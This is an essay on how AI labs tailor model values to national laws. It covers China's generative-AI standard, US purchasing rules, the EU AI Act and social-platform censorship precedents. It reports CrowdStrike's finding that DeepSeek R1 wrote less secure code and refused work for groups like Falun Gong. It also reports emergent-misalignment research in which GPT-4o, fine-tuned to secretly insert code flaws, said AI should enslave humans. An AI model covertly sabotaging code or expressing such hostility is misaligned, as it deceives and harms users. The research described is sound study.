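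In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek's R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't mention the customer. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after planning a full answer in its reasoning, while Western models almost always wrote it. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the refusals.

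The grader's errors probably don't explain the result. If it made them equally often for every description, they would make a real difference look smaller, not create one. The larger problem is that nobody outside DeepSeek knows the cause. CrowdStrike guesses that training the model to follow Chinese content rules may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things. Confirming this would require a copy of R1 trained the same way but without the political part.

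The study is suggestive evidence about localisation at best, because R1 wasn't a local version. Everyone who downloaded it got the same weights. R1 is also nearly two years old, and the effect may be weaker or stronger in newer models. But the study points to a problem that a lab could overlook. If political training in one country makes a model worse at ordinary work for a minority, that minority's clinics and shops get worse software, and no test of political answers would reveal it. Keeping the change in an adapter that the lab loads only for that country would at least protect users elsewhere.

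CrowdStrike's guess draws on research into *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour broadly. In a February 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues described fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant adding security flaws to code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. In the version published in Nature in January 2026, the rate reached 50% in some cases.

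In one of Betley and colleagues' control experiments, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. The model learned to write the same flawed code but didn't become hostile elsewhere. The apparent intention behind the examples made the difference. A model that learns to tell users "the law here doesn't let me answer that" may therefore have fewer side effects than one that learns to mislead them quietly. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used deliberately harmful code, which is very different from a national view of history.

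Testing for side effects takes little computing. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists the company's Inkling model at $4.05 per million output tokens. At that price, a lab could generate CrowdStrike's 30,250 answers for about $245 if each ran to 2,000 tokens. The hard part is thinking to include Tibetan control systems in the test.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab earns $5 of gross profit per user per year and releases four models a year. A tuned version costs $3 million per release, as in the budget above, and a system prompt costs $50,000, mostly for testing. These figures are invented, and the example initially leaves out running costs (sQ) and losses in other markets (L).

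The lab might want a separate version because local users might like it better, which would raise its gross profit in the country by 4%, or because the government might otherwise block the service, which would cost the lab everything it earns there.

| Users | Reason | Gain per year | Profit from tuning ($12 million a year) | Profit from a prompt ($0.2 million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | local taste | $10 million | −$2 million | $9.8 million |
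| 50 million | avoiding a ban | $250 million | $238 million | $249.8 million |
| 2 million | local taste | $0.4 million | −$11.6 million | $0.2 million |
| 2 million | avoiding a ban | $10 million | −$2 million | $9.8 million |

Tuning a model for one country pays only when it keeps the lab in a large market. To recover the cost, the lab needs 60 million users there if the benefit is that users prefer the tuned model, or 2.4 million if tuning avoids a ban. With a country-specific prompt instead, it needs 1 million users to recover the cost through user preference, or 40,000 by avoiding a ban.

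The table assumes that a prompt works as well as tuning, which overrates prompts. The government may reject a prompt because users can persuade the model to ignore it. If so, the 2-million-user country gets no separate version and loses the service, while the larger one gets a tuned model. If the separate version is meant to suit users' tastes rather than meet a government requirement, a prompt can still be better value even if it works less well. In the larger country, tuning would have to raise gross profit by 4.7 percentage points more than the prompt does to justify the extra $11.8 million.

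Running costs can make a separate prompt unprofitable. The 1,000-token prompt described earlier costs 10 cents per user per year on GPT-6.2 Sol at OpenAI's prices. With 2 million users, that adds $0.2 million, which wipes out the whole profit from local taste. On GPT-6.2 Astra it adds $0.8 million, and the lab loses money. A larger market doesn't help, because the running cost grows with the number of users. On Astra, 50 million users would cost $20 million a year, twice what their taste is worth. Above about 30 million users at Astra's price, a merged adapter is cheaper than the prompt because it adds no cost per token. That threshold would be higher with a shorter prompt, or if the calculation used the lab's true cost instead of the retail price.

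Cheaper testing would favour tuning. CrowdStrike had a person check only 85 answers and left the rest to an AI grader. If labs could do the same with most local judgements and tests, and a tuned version cost $1 million per release, the yearly cost would fall to $4 million. Tuning would then be worth the money in all the cases above except taste in the small country. Countries with the same law could also share a version. Three of them with 2 million users each would together justify even the $12 million version if all three threatened a ban, though their governments might still want different answers about history.

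Lost revenue in other countries could outweigh all of this. Suppose the lab has a billion users in other countries, who bring in $5 billion a year. If news of a censored version drove away 0.2% of them, the lab would lose $10 million a year, as much as it earns from the small country. It would have to lose 5% of them to cancel out the $250 million at stake in the large country.

The gain from avoiding a ban also depends on how likely the ban is. If the lab puts the chance at 10%, a version for the large country is worth $25 million on average, which still covers tuning. At the same chance, a version for the small country is worth $1 million, which covers only a prompt. Below about 5%, tuning costs more than it is worth, even with 50 million users.

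## What governments demand and can enforce

The likelihood of a ban depends on what a government demands and whether it can enforce those demands. Officials often complain about a chatbot without blocking it, and many of the rules they write would not require changing the model's values.

Their demands fall into four groups, according to what a lab has to do to the model:

| Demand | Example | Can one global model comply? | Main penalty |
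|---|---|---|---|
| Leave something out | Turkey's ban on insulting the president | Yes, if the lab drops the content everywhere | blocking, prosecution |
| Affirm an official position | India's official borders on maps | Not when another country requires a different position | prosecution, blocking |
| Stay neutral | US rules for federal purchases | Yes, while governments agree on what is neutral | lost contracts |
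| Follow a procedure | EU rules on documentation | Yes | fines |

Bans on content are fairly easy to combine, because a model that doesn't discuss a subject satisfies every country that bans it. But if 20 countries each banned 50 subjects, with little overlap, a model that complied with every ban couldn't discuss nearly 1,000 subjects with anyone, in any country.

Governments' official positions can contradict each other. India can imprison people for up to six months for publishing a map of the country that departs from the official survey. China's official map shows the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh as Chinese and encloses most of the South China Sea in a dashed line. Vietnam banned the film *Barbie* in 2023 over a map that its censors thought showed that line. A model can describe in prose who controls a territory and who claims it, but if a user asks for a map, it has to put the border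 somewhere, and India and China won't accept the same one.

Governments can disagree about what neutrality means, even if they all accept it in principle. Colorado's legislators thought their law against algorithmic discrimination would remove bias. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order criticising the law on the grounds that it might force AI models to give false results, which the White House regarded as adding bias.

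Procedures conflict least. A lab can write one set of documents for Brussels and another for Seoul without changing a single answer.

### China's rules, from training text to answers

China makes several of these demands at once. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They require content to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity.

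A service that could shape public opinion, including any general chatbot, must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A company that offers its own model normally goes through a full filing. One that builds an app on a model that has already passed can use a simpler registration.

Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules and block one that reaches Chinese users from abroad. Since January 2026 they have also been able to impose fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious breaches of the Cybersecurity Law. A large foreign company could easily pay that. The approval requirement is a much stronger constraint, because a company can't lawfully launch without approval.

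The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but it supports the filing and registration process, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as the English translation of the standard is titled, lists 31 types of risk in training data and answers:

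| Group | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | inciting subversion, harming the national image, spreading false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, gender or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | grossly inaccurate or useless answers |

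Much of this could appear in an American lab's own policies. The first group is the hardest for a global model, especially "harming the national image", which could cover a lot of ordinary journalism.

The standard applies to training text as well as answers. A provider has to sample each source, such as a website, before collecting data from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning that it contains any of the first 29 risks, the provider can't use that source. For example, if 6,000 of a foreign newspaper's 100,000 online articles contain such content, the provider can't use any of them. If only 4,000 do, it can use the rest but must filter those 4,000 out.

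Human reviewers then check at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Providers that use foreign data must also combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard sets no ratio.

These rules would force what Siegmann and Anderljung call an early fork. A lab that followed them strictly would have to train a separate model for China or filter the training text for its global model by Chinese rules. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the translation, doubts that the tougher measures can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast.

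At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. Providers build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. Because these questions target the risks directly, a model that fails one in ten of them may fail far less often in ordinary use.

A model could do well on that test by refusing to discuss politics, but another rule prevents this. It must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to produce illegal content, and it must answer all others. Appendix B of the standard describes two more question banks for checking this, each with at least 500 questions:

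- *Questions the model should refuse* cover the 17 risks in the first two groups, with at least 20 questions on each.
- *Questions the model should answer* cover China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. There are at least 20 on each.

The standard is based on a technical document from February 2024, which required a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first bank and no more than 5% of those in the second.

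Together, these rules make it hard to comply just by leaving things out. If a user asked about China's political system, a notice like the ones OpenAI promises could count as an improper refusal. The model would have to answer without harming the national image. A dry account of how the National People's Congress passes laws might be acceptable in both China and the United States, but it is hard to imagine an account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings that would be acceptable in both.

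Compliance is also an ongoing expense. Providers should update their list of at least 10,000 banned keywords weekly and their test questions monthly, and they must repeat their safety assessment after every important change to the model.

### Which model does what on a Chinese iPhone

Apple is the clearest example of a foreign company working through this system. Its original plan was to run its own models on Chinese phones with Alibaba as "the censorship layer" on top, as Bloomberg's Mark Gurman described it in February 2025 (Neowin, *Apple Intelligence in China to get a taste of censorship, says report*). The government could ask Alibaba for changes. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025) adds that users would not know the filtering was happening.

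The plan took a long time to carry out. Apple accidentally switched the features on for some mainland users of iOS 26.4, soon withdrew them, and said the launch depended on regulators, City News Service reported. Even after the July 2026 registration, Apple needed permits from the industry ministry to add Alibaba's Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang models to its phones, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026).

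The August report from Reuters about Apple's own model for China, which The Standard carried, relied on three unnamed people, and Apple didn't comment. Later announcements and the test version of the software make the division of labour between that model and the Chinese ones clearer:

| Task | Who handles it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that Siri passes on, new text and images, questions about photos and documents | Alibaba's Qwen | Apple's announcement |
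| Searching for similar images with the camera | Baidu, by default | a test of the beta |
| Rewriting, proofreading and summarising | probably Apple's own model, on the phone | an inference |
| Checking content on the phone | an unnamed Chinese company's software | code in an earlier beta |

China Daily reported Qwen's role, and the Chinese outlet DoNews reported Baidu's in *一文看清楚*. The role of Apple's own model is less certain. The regulator registered an "on-device" service from Apple, and the announcement listed rewriting and summarising separately from "Compose with Qwen". The simplest explanation is that Apple's China model does the routine work and Qwen handles what the user agrees to send out, but Apple hasn't confirmed this.

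The code for checking content closely matches the standard, which requires on-device models to have a security module that screens answers against keyword lists, keeps logs and updates itself when the device is online. TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) describes a required "security mechanism" that downloads and updates automatically. According to the wording in the code, neither Apple nor the company supplying the mechanism would receive users' requests. This could still comply with the rule on logs, because the standard lets a provider offer a way to export them from the device instead of uploading them.

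Apple tells users when it is about to send a request to Qwen, but it has announced no similar notice for the filter. A user may therefore know which company's model wrote an answer without knowing that the filter removed part of it.

By December 2, Apple hadn't released the features to the public. Developers had been testing them since November 4, and MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reported that they were due later in December with iOS 27.3. Apple will need further approvals for its other devices, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explained in *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026).

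MacDailyNews also reports, without giving a source, that phones sold in mainland China will keep the Chinese version when their owners travel abroad. If so, Beijing's rules will still apply to those phones outside China. Citizen Lab's *Engrave Danger* (2021), a study of the words Apple refused to engrave on its products, had already noted that the company's measures to please the Chinese government often appeared outside the mainland.

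The sales at stake may be smaller than Apple feared. Its shipments in China rose 24.4% year over year in the second quarter of 2026, before any of these features had arrived, according to *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (Tolomia, 2026). Sales might have grown faster with the features, though. Members of the US Congress were also considering a law to restrict American companies' reliance on Chinese AI. Apple could end up with China requiring a Chinese partner and the US forbidding one, and it couldn't resolve that conflict by changing the model's answers.

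### Washington as a customer

The First Amendment makes it hard for the American government to ban a chatbot's opinions, though courts have yet to settle how far it protects AI output. The government can still choose which models it buys. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, that tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should give accurate answers and indicate uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

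The order's main example of an ideology to avoid is diversity, equity and inclusion. A critic could fairly object that targeting one side's ideas is an odd way to define neutrality. Still, the order exempts judgements that users can see, so vendors can meet part of the demand by disclosing their instructions to the model.

The White House budget office turned the principles into purchasing rules in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors must supply an acceptable-use policy, model documentation, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests, but the guidance discourages them from demanding a model's weights. Although the principles made demands about values, the rules mostly require paperwork, which a vendor can provide while selling one global model.

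If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, an agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. The vendor's loss would depend on the contract. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for a year, so neither had much immediate revenue to lose from those deals. But a month earlier, the Defense Department had awarded four labs contracts worth up to $200 million each.

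The little public evidence suggests that vendors worked on their general products and did not build a politically different model for the government. In late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both published political bias tests of their ordinary models. The order may not have prompted this work. Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since 2024, and Meta said in April 2025, before the order, that it wanted to reduce the left-wing lean of its Llama models. ChatGPT Gov and Claude Gov, the versions made for government, also came out before the order, and their makers advertised them for security and government work, not for their politics.

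A separate government version would make little commercial sense. Many private customers also want a model that doesn't take sides, so the lab can sell the same improvement to them. And a vendor that offered a neutral model only to the government would be admitting that its other customers were getting a biased one.

### What the AI Act leaves alone

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, but the Act doesn't require it to be neutral, liberal or friendly to Europe.

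A few of the Act's provisions come closer to regulating a model's values. The Act bans AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause them significant harm. It treats systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, and its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A regulator could try to use that definition to challenge a model's politics, but the Act's accompanying code of practice lists only weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A Chinese model doesn't break any of these rules just by giving Beijing's position on Taiwan.

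Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million. It can avoid the fine by following procedures, so the threat of a fine gives it no reason to make a European version with different values.

Europeans who object to a chatbot's answers have to rely mostly on other laws. In November 2025, French prosecutors extended an investigation of the social network X after Grok produced posts denying the Holocaust, which is a crime in France. They searched X's Paris offices the following February. Few labs would mind training a global model not to deny the Holocaust, so a ban like this one doesn't require a local version.

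Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on DeepSeek in January 2025 because of how the company handled personal data, not because of its censorship. Other European rules also affect which products people can use, but not the products' values. On its *macOS 27* page, Apple says the new Siri is missing from the European release of its phone and tablet software because of the Digital Markets Act.

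### Disputes over particular answers

Other governments have mostly reacted to individual answers after somebody complained. In February 2024, an Indian user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The chatbot replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist, and a minister said the answer broke Indian law. Google said that it had worked quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini wasn't always reliable on political topics.

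A few days later, the ministry told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable or under-tested AI models in India. It dropped that requirement within two weeks, after startups and investors protested, and asked for labels and warnings instead. Meanwhile, Google had restricted Gemini's answers about elections in India and the United States, and in March it announced that it was doing the same wherever elections were due that year. Many users outside India also lost answers as a result, although Google presented this as a precaution rather than a concession to the Indian government.

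India has since relied on procedural rules and quick removal of content, neither of which prescribes what a model says about Modi. Its AI guidelines of November 2025 proposed no new AI law. Rules in force since February 2026 require labels on realistic AI-made images, audio and video, and give platforms three hours to remove unlawful material after an official order. Platforms that don't comply can lose their legal protection from liability for what users post.

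In July 2025 an Ankara court ordered a block on Grok content after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder. The order covered about 50 posts, and Grok itself stayed available. Prosecutors also opened an investigation. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison.

That same week, Grok was praising Hitler to users elsewhere. xAI deleted posts and removed an instruction telling the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. This changed Grok for everyone, so Turkey got part of what it wanted without a Turkish version. xAI probably made the change much more because of the antisemitic posts than because of the Turkish court.

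After a later dispute, X changed Grok partly worldwide and partly by country. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. X stopped all users from using the Grok account to edit photos of real people into revealing clothes, but it blocked the creation of such images only in countries where they are illegal. Both governments restored access within about a month, Indonesia on the condition that X kept its commitments. The blocks worked quickly, probably because most people elsewhere agreed with the complaint.

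Vietnam's general AI law, in force since March 2026, sorts systems by risk and gives most existing ones a year to comply. Older laws place stronger limits on political content. Article 117 of the penal code, for instance, allows prison sentences for making or spreading material against the state. A lab could complete every procedure in the new law and still have a model that produces answers Vietnamese users would risk prosecution for reposting.

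### What regulators can't reach

These laws work best against a company that runs a service, because officials can find it, fine it or block its website. They are much weaker once people have a model's weights. According to Rai (2026), Alibaba's open-weight models passed 3 billion downloads in the six months to August 2026, and other developers had made more than 300,000 variants of them. No regulator could inspect that many variants. The download count overstates how many people have the models, since one company may download the same model thousands of times.

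Someone who runs a downloaded model on a laptop needs no website and leaves no logs with a provider. China's Interim Measures apply to services for the public, so a person using a model privately isn't the target. The standard's rules for models on devices apply to providers, which can comply only if they still control the software. Apple has that control on an iPhone because it decides what the phone installs. The maker of an open-weight model loses it when somebody copies the file.

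The new owner can also change how the model answers political questions. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained, using some 40,000 example prompts, to answer questions on about 300 subjects censored in China. A government could just as easily retrain an American open-weight model to avoid subjects the government censors, without asking the developer.

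Governments can still make downloads harder to find. China has blocked Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, since 2023, though people can reach it through a virtual private network (VPN) or use copies of the site. A VPN also gets users around blocks on chatbots by making them appear to be in another country. A lab that uses internet addresses to choose which version to show will then show them the foreign one.

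However, a government can control most of the answers people see without stopping everyone who evades its rules, if it controls the few services that nearly everyone uses. Most people use whatever chatbot is on their phone and don't want to install a VPN or choose between model files. The best models also need far more computing power than a laptop has, so people who run a model on their own computer to escape the rules give up some quality.

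Governments struggle to check a chatbot thoroughly. A bank of 2,000 questions covers a tiny part of what users will ask, and a company can train its model to pass the questions it expects. Answers are even harder to predict in long conversations. China deals with this by requiring providers to monitor their own services and suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. Countries without a similar system depend on complaints, so a lab that quietly ignores a rule about values may not be caught until someone posts a screenshot of an answer that breaks it.

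## What social platforms did

Social media companies faced conflicting speech laws long before AI labs did. The largest wrote one set of rules for users everywhere. When a country's law banned a post that those rules allowed, they hid it in that country and left it up elsewhere. They built a separate product or left the country only when a government demanded much more. If AI labs follow the same pattern, most countries will get the global model with a few things missing, and very few will get a version with different values.

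### Hiding a post in one country

Until 2012, Twitter could obey a national ban only by deleting a post for everyone. In January of that year, Twitter (2012) announced that it could now withhold a post from users in one country after a valid legal request. Those users would see a box reading "Tweet withheld", while everyone else could still read the post. Twitter also used Chilling Effects, a public archive of legal demands, to publish the notices it received. It first withheld content in a single country that October, when it hid a banned neo-Nazi group's account from users in Germany.

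Withholding content only in the country that banned it made the ban much easier to obey, because readers elsewhere could still see the content. It probably also made refusing harder, because Twitter could no longer tell a government that obeying its law would mean censoring the whole world.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, first checks whether a reported post breaks its Community Standards, which apply worldwide. If the post doesn't break them but may be illegal, Meta restricts it only in the country or region concerned. It usually tells the user which authority requested the restriction, except in seven places, including India, Brazil and Hong Kong. Meta removes ads and Marketplace listings globally if they may break local law, according to its *How we assess reports of content violating local law*.

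When a platform checks its global rules first, a government's complaint can lead to content being removed in every country. In an August 2026 example from Meta's *Case studies*, Saudi Arabia asked for restrictions on 183 accounts and pages, which included satire, political speech and reporting on regional conflicts. Meta removed 92 items worldwide for breaking its own standards and hid the other 91 only in Saudi Arabia. Meta might have removed those 92 no matter who reported them, but the Saudi authorities chose which accounts it reviewed.

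### Who asks, and how often platforms agree

X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024* counts 97,006 requests to remove content in six months. X, as Twitter is now called, acted on most of them:

| Source of requests | Requests | Share of total | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 69,186 | 71.3% | 83.6% |
| Turkey | 11,107 | 11.4% | 85.7% |
| European Union | 3,831 | 3.9% | 90.4% |
| South Korea | 1,835 | 1.9% | 89.9% |
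| All others | 11,047 | 11.4% | 62.9% |

Japan's lead in requests is weak evidence of political censorship, because Twitter used to say that Japanese requests mostly concerned drugs, obscenity and moneylending. The Japan Times (2022) reported that Twitter acted on 54% of legal demands worldwide in the first half of 2021. In late 2024, the figure was 82%. Between those dates, Elon Musk bought the company and promised more free speech. Part of the increase may reflect a different mix of requests, but the change of owner clearly didn't make the company more resistant to demands overall.

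India became a much larger source of government requests soon afterwards. X told an Indian court that it had received 29,118 requests between January and June 2025 and complied with 91.49% of them, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. For the previous six months, X had counted India under "all others", a group with 11,047 requests in total. India's requests must have risen to at least 2.6 times their earlier number, unless X counted them differently for the court.

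Meta counts restricted items instead of requests. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) put the worldwide total at 84.6 million in the second half of 2024, of which more than 84 million were in Indonesia. The total fell to just over 27 million in the second half of 2025, and Indonesia still accounted for most of it, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Indonesian law requires Meta to block gambling content automatically. Only about 24,000 of the Indonesian items were restricted after reports from the communications ministry, according to Meta's *Indonesia*.

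The ministry was still unhappy. Khalisha (2026) reported in the Jakarta Post that its minister made a surprise visit to Meta's Jakarta office in March 2026 and accused the company of acting on only 28.47% of official notices. A platform can block tens of millions of items for a government and still leave it dissatisfied with how the platform handles slander and disinformation, which are much harder to recognise than casino adverts.

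The numbers are far smaller elsewhere. Meta's *India* reports that in the second half of 2025 the company restricted more than 9,000 items in India on government directions and more than 22,000 on court orders about AI-generated content featuring local politicians. Some European governments hardly used their powers. Between January and June 2025, Meta received 44 orders about illegal content on Instagram from Bulgaria, 13 from Belgium and none from Austria or Croatia (Meta, 2025).

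### Slow servers in Vietnam

Early in 2020, state-owned telecoms companies in Vietnam took Facebook's local servers offline for about seven weeks, two sources at Facebook told Reuters (*Facebook agreed to censor posts after Vietnam slowed traffic, say sources*, The Star, 2020). The servers held copies of popular content inside the country. Without them, requests had to travel over crowded international cables, which slowed Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp (Human Rights Watch, 2020). The telecoms companies restored the servers once Facebook committed to restricting more content, a source said in the same Reuters story (NDTV, 2020). Facebook confirmed that it had reluctantly agreed to restrict content the government considered illegal.

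Facebook risked losing substantial revenue in Vietnam, where Reuters reported later that year that it earned nearly $1 billion annually. That makes dR very large in the profit condition from the first section, while hiding a few thousand posts costs little.

Vietnam's government kept asking Meta to restrict content after the company's concession in 2020. Meta restricted 3,044 items in Vietnam in the whole of that year, according to the Sun Journal. A consultant quoted there said of Vietnamese officials that "they tested the limits and they won". Meta restricted more than 3,200 items in a single half-year covered by Radio Free Asia's *Facebook blocks post on alleged sex assault by Vietnamese officials* (2024), and more than 5,300 in the second half of 2025, according to Meta's *Vietnam*. The rise suggests that the concession didn't satisfy the government, but it doesn't prove that the concession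 encouraged further demands, because people may also have posted more.

Meta still refuses many government requests. In August 2026, Vietnam's public security ministry asked it to restrict 100 pages and profiles, many of them critical of the government. Meta temporarily restricted 23 in Vietnam and did not restrict the other 77.

That month the ministry also told Meta to change the algorithms of Threads, its text-based network, to spread less content about a 2025 traffic incident. Meta removed certain topics from the Trending Now list in Vietnam but left the posts in people's feeds and search results. It said it did this to keep Threads available in the country. People reading the list have no reason to suspect that topics are missing, whereas a notice can appear in place of a removed post.

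### X in India and Turkey

X has resisted India's government mainly over procedure. It objects to how officials use Sahyog, a government website for sending takedown notices to platforms. X argues that authorities all over India use the site to avoid the safeguards in the country's ordinary blocking process, according to The South First's *Karnataka HC seeks Union government’s response on X Corp’s petition* (2026). A judge in Karnataka rejected X's challenge in September 2025. Microsoft, Google, Meta and LinkedIn had joined the site by then, The Wire reported.

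X appealed, and cited its compliance rate as evidence that it didn't intend to defy Indian law. The Supreme Court has since paused four cases about Sahyog in the lower courts while it considers the government's request that it hear them itself (Bar and Bench, *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*). In August 2026, X asked a court in Gujarat to modify an order to join the portal. X was spending money to fight the system while obeying more than nine in ten of the government's requests. Even a company that cares about free speech may find it cheaper to contest the rules in general than to contest each of 29,000 requests.

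Users also challenge blocks. In September 2026 the satirist Kumar Nayan went to court because X had blocked his whole account in India (Thapliyal, 2026, *'NehrWho' Moves Delhi High Court Against Blocking Of X Account*). He could do this because he knew the account had been blocked.

Turkey pressures companies through their local offices as well as their websites. Its laws require large platforms to have a company in the country, which officials can fine. X raised its Turkish subsidiary's capital to the legal minimum of 100 million lira in 2024, according to *X*, an assessment by the Turkish free-expression group İFÖD.

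The arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, set off protests in March 2025. Turkish authorities then blocked at least 471 X accounts in under four weeks, according to Human Rights Watch's *Social Media Companies Should Resist Turkish State Censorship*. X later hid İmamoğlu's account, which had 9.7 million followers, from users in Turkey, and then said it would challenge the order to do so. Meta said it took no action on requests about the protests. Turkey fined it heavily for resisting, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Hit with Fines by Türkiye after Refusing to Restrict Content*. Meta did restrict other posts critical of the government.

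Authorities can also restrict access without the platforms' cooperation. During clashes in Istanbul in September 2025, users had trouble reaching X, Instagram, YouTube, WhatsApp and other services for about a day, according to OONI's *Throttling of Social Media in Türkiye During Protests*. Slowing traffic would hurt a chatbot less than a social platform, because text needs far less bandwidth than video, but a complete block would work equally well on both. In Brazil, a Supreme Court judge blocked X in August 2024 after it refused to suspend accounts and had no legal representative in the country. Within six weeks, X had complied and paid 28.6 million reais (about $5 million) in fines.

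### Separate products for China

Google launched a separate search site for China, Google.cn, in 2006 because its ordinary site was slow and often unreachable there. Google.cn left out results the government banned and displayed a notice when results had been removed. Google kept Gmail and its blogging service out of the country to avoid holding users' private data there. American politicians still criticised the company at a congressional hearing within weeks of the launch.

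In January 2010 Google announced that hackers based in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It said it would stop censoring results on Google.cn, and in March it redirected the site to its uncensored Hong Kong one. Google had about a third of the Chinese search market, but analysts estimated its revenue there at a few hundred million dollars a year, out of almost $24 billion worldwide, so it could afford to leave.

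When The Intercept revealed in 2018 that Google was working on another censored search engine for China, more than a thousand employees signed a letter of protest. Google told the US Senate in 2019 that it had ended the project. Such protests can stop a local version before it launches.

LinkedIn, a professional network, entered China in 2014 with a local version that followed censorship rules. At first it hid some posts by members in China from readers everywhere, saying this protected the authors, but it later reconsidered. In 2021 it hid several American journalists' profiles from users in China, which brought bad publicity in the United States. That October it said it would replace the Chinese service with a job-search app that had no social feed, citing a harder operating environment and stricter compliance requirements. It closed the app in 2023.

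Microsoft's search engine, Bing, has stayed in China. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft acted on 351 of China's 384 removal requests for Bing and its other consumer services, but on only 2 of 65 from Taiwan and none of 14 from Russia. Bing's filters have sometimes affected users outside China. On June 4, 2021, the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings, an image search for "tank man" returned nothing in the United States and several other countries. Microsoft blamed accidental human error. A year later, Citizen Lab found that Bing was leaving politically sensitive Chinese names out of its search suggestions in North America.

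ByteDance avoided much of this by keeping two products from the start. It launched Douyin, its Chinese video app, in 2016 and TikTok abroad a year later. The two apps have different users, different videos and very different rules, and TikTok isn't available in mainland China. Citizen Lab examined both apps in 2021 and found that they shared much of their code but had different settings by region.

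That separation didn't satisfy Washington. Congress passed a law in 2024 to force a sale of TikTok, and in January 2026 a joint venture led by American investors took over the app in the United States. The venture planned to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. The United States therefore got something close to a national version of a foreign platform by changing who controls it instead of specifying what it should show.

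### TikTok's country guidelines

TikTok had also varied its rules by country. In September 2019 The Guardian published leaked instructions for TikTok's moderators, which banned videos about Tiananmen Square, Tibetan independence and Falun Gong, often under general headings such as criticism of a country's political system. Moderators deleted some videos and marked others "visible to self", which hid them from everyone except the author, who might not realise this.

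TikTok had stricter guidelines for conservative countries and a separate set for Turkey. The Turkish set banned criticism of President Erdoğan, depictions of alcohol and support for gay rights. Drinking and homosexuality are legal in Turkey, so TikTok went further than the law required, apparently to avoid controversy.

ByteDance said it had withdrawn the guidelines in May 2019, before the leak, because they had been a blunt way to minimise conflict. TikTok gave local teams more say, began reporting figures on government requests, and published more detailed guidelines that applied everywhere. But in 2020 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that TikTok was hiding LGBTQ hashtags in languages including Russian and Arabic. TikTok attributed some of this to local law and some to mistakes.

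A lab that gave its model secret instructions for each country would run the same risk of a leak. Its system prompts would be easier to obtain than a moderator's handbook, because users regularly persuade chatbots to reveal them.

### When one country's order applies everywhere

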